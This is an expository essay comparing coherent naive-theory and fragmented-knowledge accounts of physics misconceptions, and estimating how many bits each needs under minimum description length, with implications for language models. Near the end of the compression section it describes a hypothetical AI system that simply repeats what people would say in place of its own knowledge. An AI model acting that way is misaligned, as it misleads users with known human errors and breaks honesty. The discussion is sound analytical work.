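# Coherent naive theories or fragmented knowledge: how compactly human misconceptions can be described

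## Two accounts of why people get things wrong

A misconception is a wrong answer or belief that recurs across people or across questions, rather than a one-off slip. Researchers in education and psychology began collecting misconceptions in earnest in the mid-1970s, and by the late 1980s a single bibliography listed hundreds of studies. Researchers still disagree about what produces the wrong answers. Some think people hold a naive theory, a small set of connected, untaught ideas that they apply consistently across a whole domain, such as motion. Others think people have a large stock of small ideas and draw on only a few of them for any given question. The debate developed around teaching, but it also concerns how long a description of people's misconceptions has to be, since a theory might take a few sentences to write down and a stock of small ideas might take a book. That length matters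 for language models, AI systems that learn by predicting human-written text, because they have to store human errors along with human knowledge.

One physics question shows how the two accounts differ. A tube bent into an arc lies flat on a table, and someone shoots a ball into one end. Students are asked to draw the ball's path after it leaves the other end. The correct path is a straight line in the direction the ball was moving as it left the tube, because nothing turns the ball once the wall stops pushing on it. Many college students instead draw a path that keeps curving the way the tube did, and sometimes the curve gradually straightens.

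### One theory behind the answer

The psychologist Michael McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, argued that people build well-developed theories of motion from everyday experience, and that these theories resemble physics from before Newton. In the impetus theory, McCloskey's name for what people believe, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The impetus gradually drains away, by itself or under outside influences, so the object slows down and stops. Medieval natural philosophers such as John Buridan held much the same view.

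On these assumptions, the ball picks up a curved impetus inside the tube and keeps curving after it leaves, and its path straightens as the impetus fades. This requires reading the first assumption to mean that impetus preserves the bend in the motion as well as the motion itself. The same two assumptions also answer questions that look quite different. If someone cuts a pendulum's string in mid-swing, the bob would continue along its arc for a while, then drop straight down once its impetus was gone. If someone tosses a ball in the air, the hand's upward force would exceed gravity at first, fade until it equaled gravity at the top, and then become weaker than gravity. To a physicist, ignoring the air, gravity is the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand.

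A person with the impetus theory therefore doesn't need to learn each wrong answer separately, and an observer who knows the theory can predict the answers. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, call knowledge of this kind "compactly characterizable", meaning that it can be described relatively briefly, but they do not think naive physics is like that.

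### Many small ideas behind the same answer

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, is the main proponent of the rival view, knowledge in pieces. On this view, untaught knowledge consists of hundreds or thousands of small ideas without the structure of a theory. diSessa calls the most common kind p-prims, short for phenomenological primitives, and lists examples in *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea* (2002). "Force as mover" is the idea that things go in the direction you push them. "Dying away" is the idea that motion fades by itself, like the sound of a struck bell. "Ohm's p-prim", named after the law of electric circuits, is the idea that more effort gives more result and more resistance gives less.

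Another p-prim, "guiding", is the idea that a fixed path makes an object move along it, and it applies to the tube problem. Wittmann's dissertation chapter *A Proposed Model of Student Learning* illustrates it with a ball that has been following a curved wall and keeps curving after the wall ends. If dying away also applies, the curve straightens with distance. Together, the two p-prims explain the same drawing McCloskey did, including the straightening, without assuming that people hold any view about internal forces.

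P-prims work differently from beliefs. When a person recognizes one in a situation, what happens next feels obvious. The person usually can't say why it happens, because the p-prim is where explanation stops. Two p-prims may fit the same situation and suggest different outcomes, with nothing to decide between them. In *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"* (2018), diSessa adds that it is a category error to call a p-prim true or false. Force as mover, for example, works well for a box at rest on the floor but fails for a rolling ball, which moves off at a slant when kicked sideways. It also makes no sense to say that someone believes a p-prim, because a p-prim doesn't always come to mind when it is relevant.

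On this account, a person's answer depends on triggers, the features of a question or situation that call up one fragment of knowledge instead of another. A description of someone's naive physics would therefore need to include the triggers as well as the fragments.

Jim Minstrell, who taught high-school physics in Washington State, developed a similar idea from his classroom work. Minstrell's "facets" are pieces of reasoning close to what students actually say, such as "heavier things fall faster", and Minstrell and colleagues have tracked hundreds of them in elementary physics. Wittmann suggests treating facets as p-prims applied to a particular setting, but the same p-prim can lead to different answers. In one of Minstrell's questions, Sam and Shirley lean against each other without moving, and Sam is the stronger and heavier of the two. Asked who pushes harder, some students pick Sam,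 who is bigger. Others pick Shirley, reasoning that Sam is hard to move and so Shirley must be working at it. The forces are in fact equal. Both wrong answers fit Ohm's p-prim, so an observer who knew exactly which p-prim a student was using might still be unable to predict the student's answer.

diSessa's best-known case turns the fragments against the impetus theory directly. In an extended series of interviews, a first-year college student, J, explained a tossed ball correctly, with gravity as the only force. The interviewer then asked what happens at the peak of the toss. J started again, this time with two influences in competition, tried air resistance as the second one, and after some minutes settled on an upward force from the hand that weakens until gravity takes over. That is the impetus account of the toss, near enough word for word. diSessa traces it to four p-prims: force as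 mover, dying away, and two more about opposed efforts, in which they either cancel or one overcomes the other. In later sessions J went back and forth between the two explanations, and at the end said that they were really the same. Another student, K, began with the two-force story, reconsidered when the interviewer's questions shifted the focus, and dropped it for good.

Because J is one student, and the interviewer chose the question about the peak to tempt J into thinking about balance, the case can't show that impetus explanations usually come about this way. But it shows that a student can give an explanation very like the impetus theory without having held that theory an hour before, so a single such explanation is weak evidence that a student holds the theory.

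### Where the other researchers stand

diSessa, in *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (2014), traces the two camps to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn held that in a scientific revolution a whole framework gives way at once, because its parts hang together. Stephen Toulmin replied that even mature sciences contain only pockets of logical order. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey took up Kuhn's side for children. In Carey's account a young child's idea of an animal is bound up with wants and goals, and the child has to replace that concept, not merely add facts to it, before arriving at biology. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman draw an even closer parallel between children and scientists, especially for children's ideas about other minds. The field's nickname for this family of views is the "theory theory".

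Stella Vosniadou defends a weaker version of the coherent-theory account. In Vosniadou's view, children have a framework theory before any science lessons, a loose but coherent set of background assumptions that is less explicit and less consistent than a scientific theory. One such assumption, already present in infancy, is that some things start moving by themselves and others don't. In *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science* (2019), Vosniadou accepts that p-prims may exist but doubts that they could come first. A child could hardly form Ohm's p-prim without some prior idea of agents, of effort, and of the size and weight of what they push.

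Vosniadou also places the origin of many misconceptions later than McCloskey or diSessa does. Pupils fit what the teacher tells them into the framework they already have, producing hybrid explanations. A child may explain night by saying that the sun goes behind the mountains and also that the earth moves. Some hybrids are fairly coherent, while others, like this one, are just two explanations side by side. Predicting such an answer would require knowing the child's background assumptions and roughly what the lesson contained.

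Micheline Chi attributes errors to placing a concept in the wrong category. Students treat force as a substance that an object can contain, whereas physics treats it as part of a process. They also look for a single agent behind diffusion or natural selection, which result from many simultaneous interactions that no agent controls. One misplaced concept can lead to many wrong answers, so Chi's account is also fairly compact, at least for the topics it covers.

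David Hammer's "resources" belong on the side of knowledge in pieces. Elby's *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* contrasts them with the view that students carry stable misconceptions from one situation to the next, and quotes an example written with Hammer. A student thinks that a desk sliding across the floor at constant speed must have a net force pushing it forward, but also that a ball thrown in outer space drifts on forever. A student who held the general belief that motion requires a force should have got the ball wrong too. Hammer and Elby propose instead that the student draws on two different ideas, neither of them mistaken in itself. The desk calls up the idea of a continuing cause, like the one that keeps a light bulb lit, while the ball calls up the idea of a cause that starts something and then stops, like a hammer striking a bell.

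The two accounts may be compatible. Hammer and David Brown, like diSessa, treat knowledge as a complex system, and Vosniadou sees no conflict between that approach and framework theories, since larger structures can form out of the pieces. If that is right, the question is how much structure has formed, in whom, and on which topics. This seems a better question than the original one, but it is harder to test, because a view that allows for any amount of structure rules out very little until someone says how much to expect.

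Despite these differences, the camps agree that people's errors have some pattern and survive teaching. As diSessa puts it, "No one thinks children are completely unsystematic" about physics or biology. The camps differ on why the errors survive. Theory theorists argue that the old theory's coherence protects each part of it from piecemeal correction. Vosniadou argues that everyday experience continues to support the old ideas after the lesson. For diSessa, the p-prims never go away, and a trained physicist still uses some of them as shortcuts in the cases where they work.

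### Prediction, compression and the case for truth

Here, a predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to what people will say. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Better prediction allows shorter descriptions. If two people have copies of the same predictor, one can use it to send the other a long transcript of student interviews in a compact form. The sender needs only a very short signal to confirm a word that the predictor gave a probability close to one, but a longer signal to identify a word that it gave a low probability. The receiver uses the same predictor to recover the transcript exactly, and the whole message gets shorter as the predictor improves.

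Claude Shannon used this connection in 1951 to estimate how much information English text carries, according to *LLMZip* (2023), which compresses English with a modern language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can turn any predictor into a lossless compressor and any compressor into a predictor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) notes that language models make strong compressors, but the predictors people have built from compressors are rather poor. It also proves an equivalence between good language models and good compressors of a particular kind.

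Description length is the number of bits needed to state the predictor, or model, plus the number needed to state the data given that model. A bit is one yes-or-no choice. The model has to be stated only once, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) observes that its size becomes negligible when spread over enough text. Surprises in the data add bits each time they occur.

In text about the tube question, some people write that the ball goes straight and others that it curves. A model that gave the straight line all the probability would incur a very large loss whenever someone wrote the other answer, so a good predictor has to give the curve some probability, and should preferably represent who gives that answer and when. Representing the ball's path correctly is not enough, because, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) puts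 it, "models compress text, not reality".

One argument nonetheless holds that compression favors truth. In mechanics, one short theory gives the correct answers about the tube, the pendulum, the toss and many problems nobody has posed yet. If human errors form a long list with no theory behind it, each entry takes extra bits to describe. The compression advantage of truth is the number of bits saved because true answers can be described more briefly than the false answers people give, and a system under pressure to compress might be expected to favor the shorter description. Krestnikov notes that this depends on how systematic the errors are. If they are random, the learner has to memorize a separate wrong answer for every problem, but if they follow a false system about as simple as the true one, compression gives no reason to prefer either. Krestnikov offers this as the motivation for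 a set of experiments and does not claim to have shown that language models work this way.

The old dispute about the curved tube bears directly on that condition. If McCloskey is right, people's errors about motion follow from two sentences, and the truth is little or no shorter to describe. If diSessa is right, the errors take more bits to describe, since the predictor has to store the fragments and their triggers. But one fragment applies to many questions, so the errors still take far fewer bits than random noise. The number of bits each account requires has to be calculated.

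Even if the correct theory is much shorter to describe than people's errors, a trained model won't necessarily prefer the correct answer, meaning give it more probability than its share of the training data. A model with enough capacity and enough text predicts best by matching how often people give each answer in each situation, however long a description of their errors has to be. It will prefer the correct answer only if it learns the errors less fully than the theory, because it has too little capacity or training or because the errors have no pattern to learn.

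## How many bits it takes to describe human errors under each account

Statisticians use description length to compare explanations. Jorma Rissanen developed the method, called minimum description length, in a series of papers starting in 1978. In its simplest form, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A description made of these two parts is called a two-part code.

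In one of Grünwald's examples, someone drops objects from various heights, records the heights and falling times, and wants to send the results to a colleague. They could send every height and time in full, but it is shorter to send the formula that Newton's law gives for falling bodies, the heights, and the small differences between the measured and calculated times. A poor formula doesn't help, because it leaves large differences to send. A very elaborate formula can fit every measurement exactly, but the formula itself takes too long to state.

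The standard value of L(D|H) is –log2 P bits, where P is the probability the hypothesis gives the data. An outcome with probability one half therefore takes 1 bit to state, and one with probability one eighth takes 3. L(H) is harder to set. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and quite a short one in another, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes "a considerable degree of freedom" in setting up any two-part code.

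The psychologists' dispute is partly about description length, although nobody in it counts bits. diSessa and colleagues deny that naive physics is "compactly characterizable", if only because p-prims and facets are so numerous and relatively independent. They add that a person with thirty distinct ways of thinking about a domain has no theory of it, even if the thirty never conflict. But having more ideas doesn't always mean needing more bits. Over many answers, a hundred ideas that everyone applies in the same places may take fewer bits to describe than five ideas that people apply unpredictably.

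### A test with thirty questions

Suppose students take a multiple-choice test of 30 questions with five options each, and a sender transmits their answers to a receiver. Both have the question sheet, so only the answers have to be encoded. If the receiver knows nothing about the students, each option has probability 1/5 and each answer takes log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. One student's answers then take 30 × log2 5 ≈ 69.7 bits.

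Now suppose that every student holds one of eight equally common theories. Each theory gives one answer to every question, and a student departs from it on 5% of the questions, choosing each of the other four options equally often. Naming the student's theory takes 3 bits. An answer that follows the theory has probability 0.95, so it takes 0.07 bits. A slip takes 6.3 bits, 4.3 to record that the student slipped and 2 to identify the option chosen. The average is 0.386 bits per question, so describing the student's 30 answers takes 3 + 30 × 0.386 = 14.6 bits, about a fifth of the original figure.

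A second group of students has no theories. On each question, these students choose the most popular option half the time and the other four 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time. Their answers are independent of each other, so a receiver who has seen 29 of a student's answers can predict the thirtieth no better than one who has seen none. Each answer takes an average of 1.79 bits to describe, and a student's 30 answers take 53.6 bits.

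diSessa and colleagues write that students' ideas "are not random and chaotic", so this second group does not match the students that knowledge in pieces describes. Suppose instead that a given question nearly always triggers the same fragment in everyone and leads to the same wrong option. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020), a study of a widely used physics test, describes something close to this when it defines misconceptions, under knowledge in pieces, as consistently activated p-prims. The receiver now needs a table of the usual wrong option for each question. With four wrong options per question, each entry takes 2 bits and the whole table takes 60, but the sender sends it only once for the entire population. After that, describing a student who departs from the table on 5% of the questions takes 30 × 0.386 = 11.6 bits. That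 is slightly less than for a student with a theory, because the sender does not need to specify which of the eight theories the student holds.

| How students answer | Stated once, for everyone | Stated for each student |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver knows nothing | nothing | 69.7 bits |
| One of eight theories, 5% slips | the eight theories | 14.6 bits |
| Independent answers, odds 50/30/10/5/5 | which option has which odds: 177 bits | 53.6 bits |
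| Fragments, triggers alike in everyone, 5% slips | the usual wrong options: 60 bits | 11.6 bits |
| Fragments, triggers different in everyone, 5% slips | nothing | 71.6 bits |

Fragments can therefore be described compactly when students share the same triggers, since in a class of a hundred the shared table adds 0.6 bits per student. When triggers vary from person to person, as in the last row, each student needs a private table. The 60 bits for that table plus 11.6 bits for the answers are more than it takes to copy out the answers directly. A private table saves bits only if the same student answers the same questions repeatedly, which rarely happens in a predictor's training text, written by millions of strangers.

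Triggers can also be unreliable within one person. In Minstrell's question about Sam and Shirley leaning on each other, Ohm's p-prim led some students to one wrong answer and some to the other. If every question on the test left two options equally likely, with the same 5% of slips, describing one student's answers would take 39.5 bits. That number would fall only if researchers discovered what makes students choose one option over the other, and a more complete list of p-prims wouldn't lower it.

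Each row of the table describes a different population, so the smallest number doesn't identify the best account of real students. The numbers are useful because they show that a wrong model takes extra bits. If the receiver relies on the table of usual wrong options, but students choose the listed option only half the time and scatter evenly over the rest, each student takes 95.9 bits, far more than with no model. In principle, then, we can use real answers to compare the accounts. The better description is the one that takes fewer bits in total, including the bits needed to describe the model.

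### When a theory is worth its length

A theory and a table may give the same answers, but which is shorter depends on how many kinds of question there are. Questions are of the same kind if one table entry covers them all. The table takes 2 bits per kind, so a theory is shorter once there are more than L/2 kinds, where L is the theory's length in bits, including everything the receiver needs to work out the answers.

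Neither McCloskey nor diSessa does this calculation for the impetus theory, so the figures here are rough estimates. McCloskey's two-sentence statement of the theory is a little under 400 characters long. English text compresses to very roughly one bit per character, so the theory takes about 400 bits. The table takes two bits per kind of question, so the theory becomes the shorter description at around 200 kinds. On a 30-question test, the table takes only 60 bits. The true break-even point is probably higher, because the curved-tube answer doesn't follow from the two sentences without the added assumption that impetus preserves the bend in a motion.

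For a questionnaire of ordinary length, a table of people's answers is shorter than a theory that would produce them, so brevity alone can't show that people hold the theory. The theory's advantage is that it also covers questions that aren't on the questionnaire, which the table doesn't. Supporters of the naive-theory account would presumably accept this, because they claim that naive theories generalize. The evidence therefore has to come from new situations rather than from a good fit to the old ones.

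The same rough method gives a length for the fragments. A facet such as "heavier things fall faster" takes about 26 characters, so several hundred facets come to perhaps ten thousand bits, or little more than a kilobyte. Five thousand p-prims, with a generous 100 bits each for the idea and its triggers, would take about 60 kilobytes. That is small compared with the billions of adjustable numbers in which a large language model stores what it learns. diSessa and colleagues would object that p-prims are probably bodily and visual expectations, which words capture badly, so the real figure for a human mind could be far larger. But a language model only has to predict what p-prims lead people to write.

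If that is right, the length of the list won't keep a large model from learning human errors, but complicated triggers might. Suppose the choice of wrong answer depends on ten yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether the object is heavy or whether someone is touching it. A full table then covers 1,024 combinations and takes about 2,000 bits. With twenty features that interact freely, it covers more than a million combinations and takes about 2 million bits. A large model could still store that table, but it couldn't learn most of the entries, because people would have written about only a small fraction of the combinations.

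A language model never receives a table or a theory, so it has to learn the pattern from the answers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a code that suits this situation better than the two-part code. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender transmits a first batch of answers, both train on it, the sender uses the trained network to encode the next batch, and so on. The sender never transmits the network itself. The full transmission takes more bits than encoding the same answers with the final network would, and this excess, called the regret, takes the place of L(H).

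In the thirty-question test, a receiver might know that every question has a favorite wrong option without knowing which option it is. The first student's answers would take about 2 bits per question, and later students' answers would soon take about 0.4. The table's 60 bits are still part of the total, because the receiver's poor guesses about the first student or two add extra bits.

Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained network if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. That condition fails when people answer the same question differently and nothing in the text distinguishes one person from another. So the theorem doesn't apply to human errors as it stands, though the method of counting bits still does.

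### What counts as one kind of question

The break-even formula requires counting kinds of question, but diSessa and colleagues doubt that there is a neutral way to do this. In the theoretical half of their 2004 article, they argue that "coherent" and "fragmented" have no clear definition, and they propose replacing them with more specific properties of a person's knowledge.

diSessa and colleagues use "contextuality" to mean the range of situations in which a person applies an idea. The range may have fuzzy edges, so that a student sees an idea in a situation and a little later no longer does. The ranges of two ideas may overlap, with nothing to determine which idea applies. Ranges may also shift with teaching. In a study that diSessa and colleagues cite, David Brown and John Clement needed only about twenty minutes to get students to see "springiness" in objects where they don't usually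 see it, and the students went on seeing it. The clearest case of fragmentation, which diSessa and colleagues call "crowded-irregular", combines many ideas with overlapping, ad hoc and perhaps unstable ranges. A large number of ideas lengthens a table that the sender states once, while overlap and instability add bits to every answer that every student gives.

Relational structure is their term for how ideas are connected. They imagine one person with many ideas that follow from each other almost like theorems, and another with few ideas that are only loosely similar, and ask which of the two is more coherent. They think the question has no answer until someone defines "coherent" better. Comparing description lengths answers the narrower question of which set of ideas takes fewer bits to state. The larger set may well have the shorter description, because ideas that follow from others don't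 have to be stated separately. But a short description isn't quite what people mean by coherence, since a list of five unrelated rules is also short.

Their remaining concern is specification, meaning how much a researcher has to say to describe a concept adequately. They list five aspects of a concept like force.

- When does a force exist? Physicists hold that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, and most beginners deny this.
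- Roughly how large is it, and which forces are equal or negligible?
- What sort of thing is it? To a physicist it is neither an object nor something inside an object.
- How do several forces combine? Physicists add them as vectors, whereas beginners may think that they cancel or that one overcomes another.
- What does a force cause? In physics it causes acceleration, but beginners more often infer speed.

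McCloskey's two sentences cover some of these aspects but omit others, such as how two impetuses in one object would combine. Readers usually supply the missing bits from their own common sense, so a theory may look compact only because its statement is incomplete. diSessa and colleagues worry about a related mistake, in which a researcher credits someone with a single theory after leaving out the details that would have revealed several ideas. Their interviews, designed with the longer list in mind, found less consistency than an earlier study had.

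Even with a full specification, it is still hard to count the ideas in each view, because people differ on which situations are alike. Some preschoolers in those interviews said that the color of a block affected the forces on it, so questions that the researchers had meant to be identical were different questions to them. Ordinary thinking can also group situations that physics does not. In ordinary thinking, a pair of scales and a person's karma can both be out of balance, but the physicist's concept of balance does not apply to karma. diSessa and colleagues conclude that "each view fragments the others' contexts", and that it may never be possible to decide whether intuitive physics or intuitive psychology is more fragmented. They allow an exception where two views cover the same range of situations, because one can then count the ideas in each.

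Perhaps the worst mistake is to use an expert's grouping of problems, without noticing, when counting the separate ideas behind people's errors. A physicist regards the curved tube, the pendulum and the tossed ball as one kind of problem because Newton's laws apply to all three in the same way. By that standard, Newton's laws will always look unified, and almost any other way of grouping the problems will look fragmented.

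### How far the choice of language matters

Computer scientists have a similar problem with description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem partly solves this problem by showing that, for any two general-purpose languages, the two lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give a short proof in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* An interpreter written in the first language can run programs in the second. Putting the interpreter in front of a program in the second language turns it into a program in the first, so the shortest program in the first language can't be longer than the interpreter plus the shortest program in the second.

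The fixed number hardly matters when the data are long enough, even if it is large, as it may be for LISP and Python (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). Some cognitive scientists take this as a reason to ignore the issue. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, for instance, treats complexity as something one can "abstract away from the particular language".

Ignoring the choice of description language is harder to justify for naive theories, because they are small. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Andrei Kolmogorov's 1965 remark that reasonable languages should agree to within hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands. That would be close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but not to compare a 60-bit table with a 400-bit theory, because a different language could reverse which is shorter.

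Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, faced this difficulty with the short strings of zeros and ones that people produce when they try to be random. They call the choice of language "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, since one can always invent a language in which a given sequence has the shortest possible program. They therefore built a limited language from operations that people plausibly carry out in their heads, such as printing and repeating. A short program in an ordinary programming language can produce the binary digits of pi, but people don't notice the pattern, so Romano and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that wouldn't rate the digits as simple because of it.

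The number of bits needed to describe an account depends on the language used, much as the count of contexts in diSessa's argument depends on the concepts used to count them. One can make a favored account look simple on either measure by choosing vocabulary that suits it. For example, the impetus theory takes very few bits to describe in a language that already includes the word "impetus".

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, go further and propose that an intuitive theory is a small programming language. Like SQL, a language for querying databases, it makes programs short within its own domain and is of little use elsewhere. If they are right, the language is part of what people learn, so we shouldn't expect to find a neutral language for describing their ideas. The description length of the language should then be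 included in L(H), the description length of the model.

The parallel has limits. The invariance theorem restricts how much the description length of the same data can differ between two languages, whereas diSessa and colleagues are also asking which situations belong in the data. Adding questions about karma to a physics test changes the data, and no theorem limits how much that affects the comparison. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2013) raises this difficulty for science in general, noting that one could in principle compare theories by how well they compress the evidence, but that rival theories rarely address exactly the same evidence. The theorem also assumes languages in which one can write any program, and the ideas a ten-year-old uses to answer a question about falling stones may be nothing like such a language.

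Both difficulties are smaller for a language model than for a psychologist. The training text fixes the data to be described, and the network's design and training procedure fix the language for describing them. One could, in principle, measure how many bits a particular model needed to learn the errors in a particular body of text. The result would apply only to that model and that text, and it wouldn't show how the people who wrote the text organize their ideas.

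### A shorter truth and a truthful answer

The argument that compression favors truth holds only if the true theory is shorter than a description of people's errors, which isn't always the case. For example, one of the false rules that Krestnikov invented for training experiments expands a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac, and this rule is, if anything, shorter than the correct one. The impetus theory may also be shorter than Newton's laws, at least for anyone who already believes that pushing makes things go.

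In the example that Chandra and colleagues work out in detail, the false theory is strictly smaller than the correct one. They treat their programming language memo, which describes what people know, want and think, as a model of an adult's understanding of minds. A smaller version, memo-junior, leaves out the instructions for what an agent "thinks" and "observes" but keeps the one for what an agent "knows". They describe a standard test in both languages. A child finds that a candy box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. A memo program can represent the friend's false belief and correctly predicts candy. The closest memo-junior program gives the friend access to what the child knows, so it predicts a pencil, as three-year-olds usually do. Every memo-junior program is also a memo program, so the correct theory needs extra bits in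 this example.

A child still has a reason to acquire the longer theory. Chandra and colleagues cite *Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Goodman, Baker and colleagues, 2006), which describes a computer model of a learner that switches to a richer theory of other people once the theory's better predictions outweigh its greater complexity. The learner's data are people's actions, and people sometimes act on false beliefs. A system whose data were three-year-olds' answers would have no reason to switch, because the shorter theory already predicts those answers.

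Even where the truth takes fewer bits to describe than the errors, a predictor that compresses text well may not favor the correct answer. Krestnikov's breakdown of the total description length helps explain why. Suppose a body of text answers every question both correctly and incorrectly. To describe it, a predictor must encode the true theory, the errors, which of the two each answer came from, and whatever detail in the answers is still unspecified. The true theory may take the fewest bits, but the predictor has to encode the other parts too.

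Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true theory takes 400 bits to describe. People's errors are fragments with regular triggers, covering 1,000 kinds of question at 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits in total. The truth then has a compression advantage of 1,600 bits. The text contains a million answers, half of them correct, with nothing to show which are which. A predictor that stores both the theory and the errors needs 2,400 bits for them and 1 bit per answer, or about 1.0 million bits in total. A predictor that stores only the theory has to treat the four wrong options as equally likely, so it needs 1 bit for each correct answer and 3 for each wrong one, or about 2.0 million bits in total. Storing the errors takes 2,000 extra bits but saves an average of 1 bit per answer, so it shortens the total after about 2,000 answers.

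So the better predictor stores the errors, and it gives the correct answer a probability of one half, equal to its share of the text. The 1,600-bit advantage does not change that probability. This fits Grünwald's reading of the principle, in which preferring short descriptions is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple theories are more likely to be true. As the data increase, the strategy selects increasingly complex models.

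The predictor that stores only the true theory also gives the correct answer a probability of one half. It splits the other half equally among four wrong options, at one eighth each, so its most probable answer is the correct one. This looks like a preference for the truth, but errors as a group still receive half the probability. Krestnikov therefore divides the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of the correct answer and every false answer that could have appeared. When correct and incorrect answers are equally common, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. Only a higher score shows a preference for the correct answer. In Krestnikov's experiments, this preference did not grow with the length of the false rule.

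Identifying the source of an answer can take no extra bits if the surrounding text already reveals it. A good predictor will predict the straight path after a page of a physics textbook and the curved one after a student's explanation of how impetus fades, using the same knowledge of mechanics in both cases.

Differences in description length may even work against truthful answers. The discussion of *a problem and three ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, considers an AI system that already has to predict people for other reasons and is then trained to answer questions. Such a system might learn just to say what a person would say. To answer from its own knowledge, it would also have to learn to translate that knowledge into human language, which would take additional bits. The system has already learned how people go wrong, so repeating their errors would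 take no additional bits, even if the errors took very long to describe.

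## Interviews about force, scored against candidate theories

The thirty-question test used invented students, but researchers have interviewed real ones for much the same purpose. Since 2002, teams in several countries have shown children drawings of stones lying on the ground, falling or flying through the air, and asked whether there is a force on each stone and why. They check whether a child's answers all fit a single meaning of "force".

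The researchers list the meanings that people might give the word "force" and work out how someone who held each meaning consistently would answer every question. They then compare each child's answers with each predicted set and count the mismatches. They classify a child as holding a particular meaning if the child's answers have few or no mismatches with the set for that meaning, and as inconsistent if the answers fit none of the sets.

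A child's answer to one question rarely shows what the child means by "force". Suppose a child says there is no force on a stone on the ground because nobody is pushing it. The child may think that only moving things have force, or that force is the same thing as pushing. To find out which, the interviewer shows the child a man pushing hard on a stone that doesn't move. The child will say there is a force if they equate force with pushing, but not if they think force requires motion.

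### Seven meanings in a Greek school

The strongest evidence for a few coherent meanings of force comes from Ioannides and Vosniadou, in *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002). They interviewed 105 pupils at one school in Thessaloniki, 15 from kindergarten and 30 each from the fourth, sixth and ninth grades. Each interview had 27 questions about large and small stones and balloons, of which 20 were about a single object and seven were comparisons of two situations.

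The analysis began with four core meanings:

- Internal force is something an object has because it is big or heavy. It is close to what English speakers call strength.
- Acquired force is something an object gains when it starts moving and loses when it stops, much like McCloskey's impetus.
- The force of push or pull is what a person or other agent exerts on an object, whether or not the object moves.
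- The force of gravity is the attraction between an object and the earth.

Many pupils' answers fitted one of the first two meanings. Only one pupil's answers fitted push or pull, and none fitted gravity alone, because every pupil who mentioned gravity also mentioned other forces. Most of the remaining pupils' answers fitted a variant or a combination of the core meanings. Anna, a fourth grader, thought a heavy stone at rest had force and a stone that a man had thrown had more, which combines internal with acquired force. Katerina, a kindergartner, by contrast thought the thrown stone had no force, because the man had managed to throw it, and the stone on the ground had force, because he couldn't.

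| Meaning of "force" | Kindergarten | 4th grade | 6th grade | 9th grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Internal, reduced by movement | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Internal and acquired | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| Acquired | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Acquired, and push or pull | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Push or pull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gravity and other forces | 0 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
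| None consistently | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

Of the 105 pupils, 93 (88.6%) used one of seven meanings of force consistently. The meanings also changed with age in an orderly way. The youngest pupils mostly thought of force as a property of big and heavy things, while most sixth graders connected it with motion. By the ninth grade, after lessons in mechanics, nearly all had added pushes or gravity to acquired force. Ioannides and Vosniadou concluded that even the youngest children had organized their experience into an explanatory framework, contrary to diSessa's view.

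Only 30 of the 93 consistent pupils held a core meaning by itself. Ioannides and Vosniadou classified the other 63 using variants or combinations, which they worked out after comparing the pupils' answers with the four original meanings. The 88.6% therefore measures how well the seven meanings fit the answers they were partly based on. Only new interviews could show whether the seven fit other children.

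### How much leeway the scoring allowed

Ioannides and Vosniadou counted pupils as holding a meaning of force even if their answers departed from its strictest reading. For internal force, they accepted a pupil who saw force in all four stones and balloons, in the two stones only, in the two big objects only, or in the big stone alone. Pupils who combined internal and acquired force could say that a stone balanced on a pointed hilltop had no force because it was unsteady, or extra force because it was about to fall. The category "gravity and other forces" covered five patterns, and the most common accounted for only about half of its members.

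The scoring key allows some leeway in which answers count as the internal force meaning. The 20 questions about single objects came in five groups of four, and the key accepts four patterns of yes and no for each of four groups and three for the remaining group. If a pupil could choose freely in each group, 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 different sets of answers would count as the same meaning. Twenty yes-or-no questions can produce over a million sets, so the key still excludes more than 99.9% of them, and a pupil answering at random would almost never have fitted. The leeway matters more for the number of meanings, since two children counted as holding the same meaning may disagree about half the objects they see.

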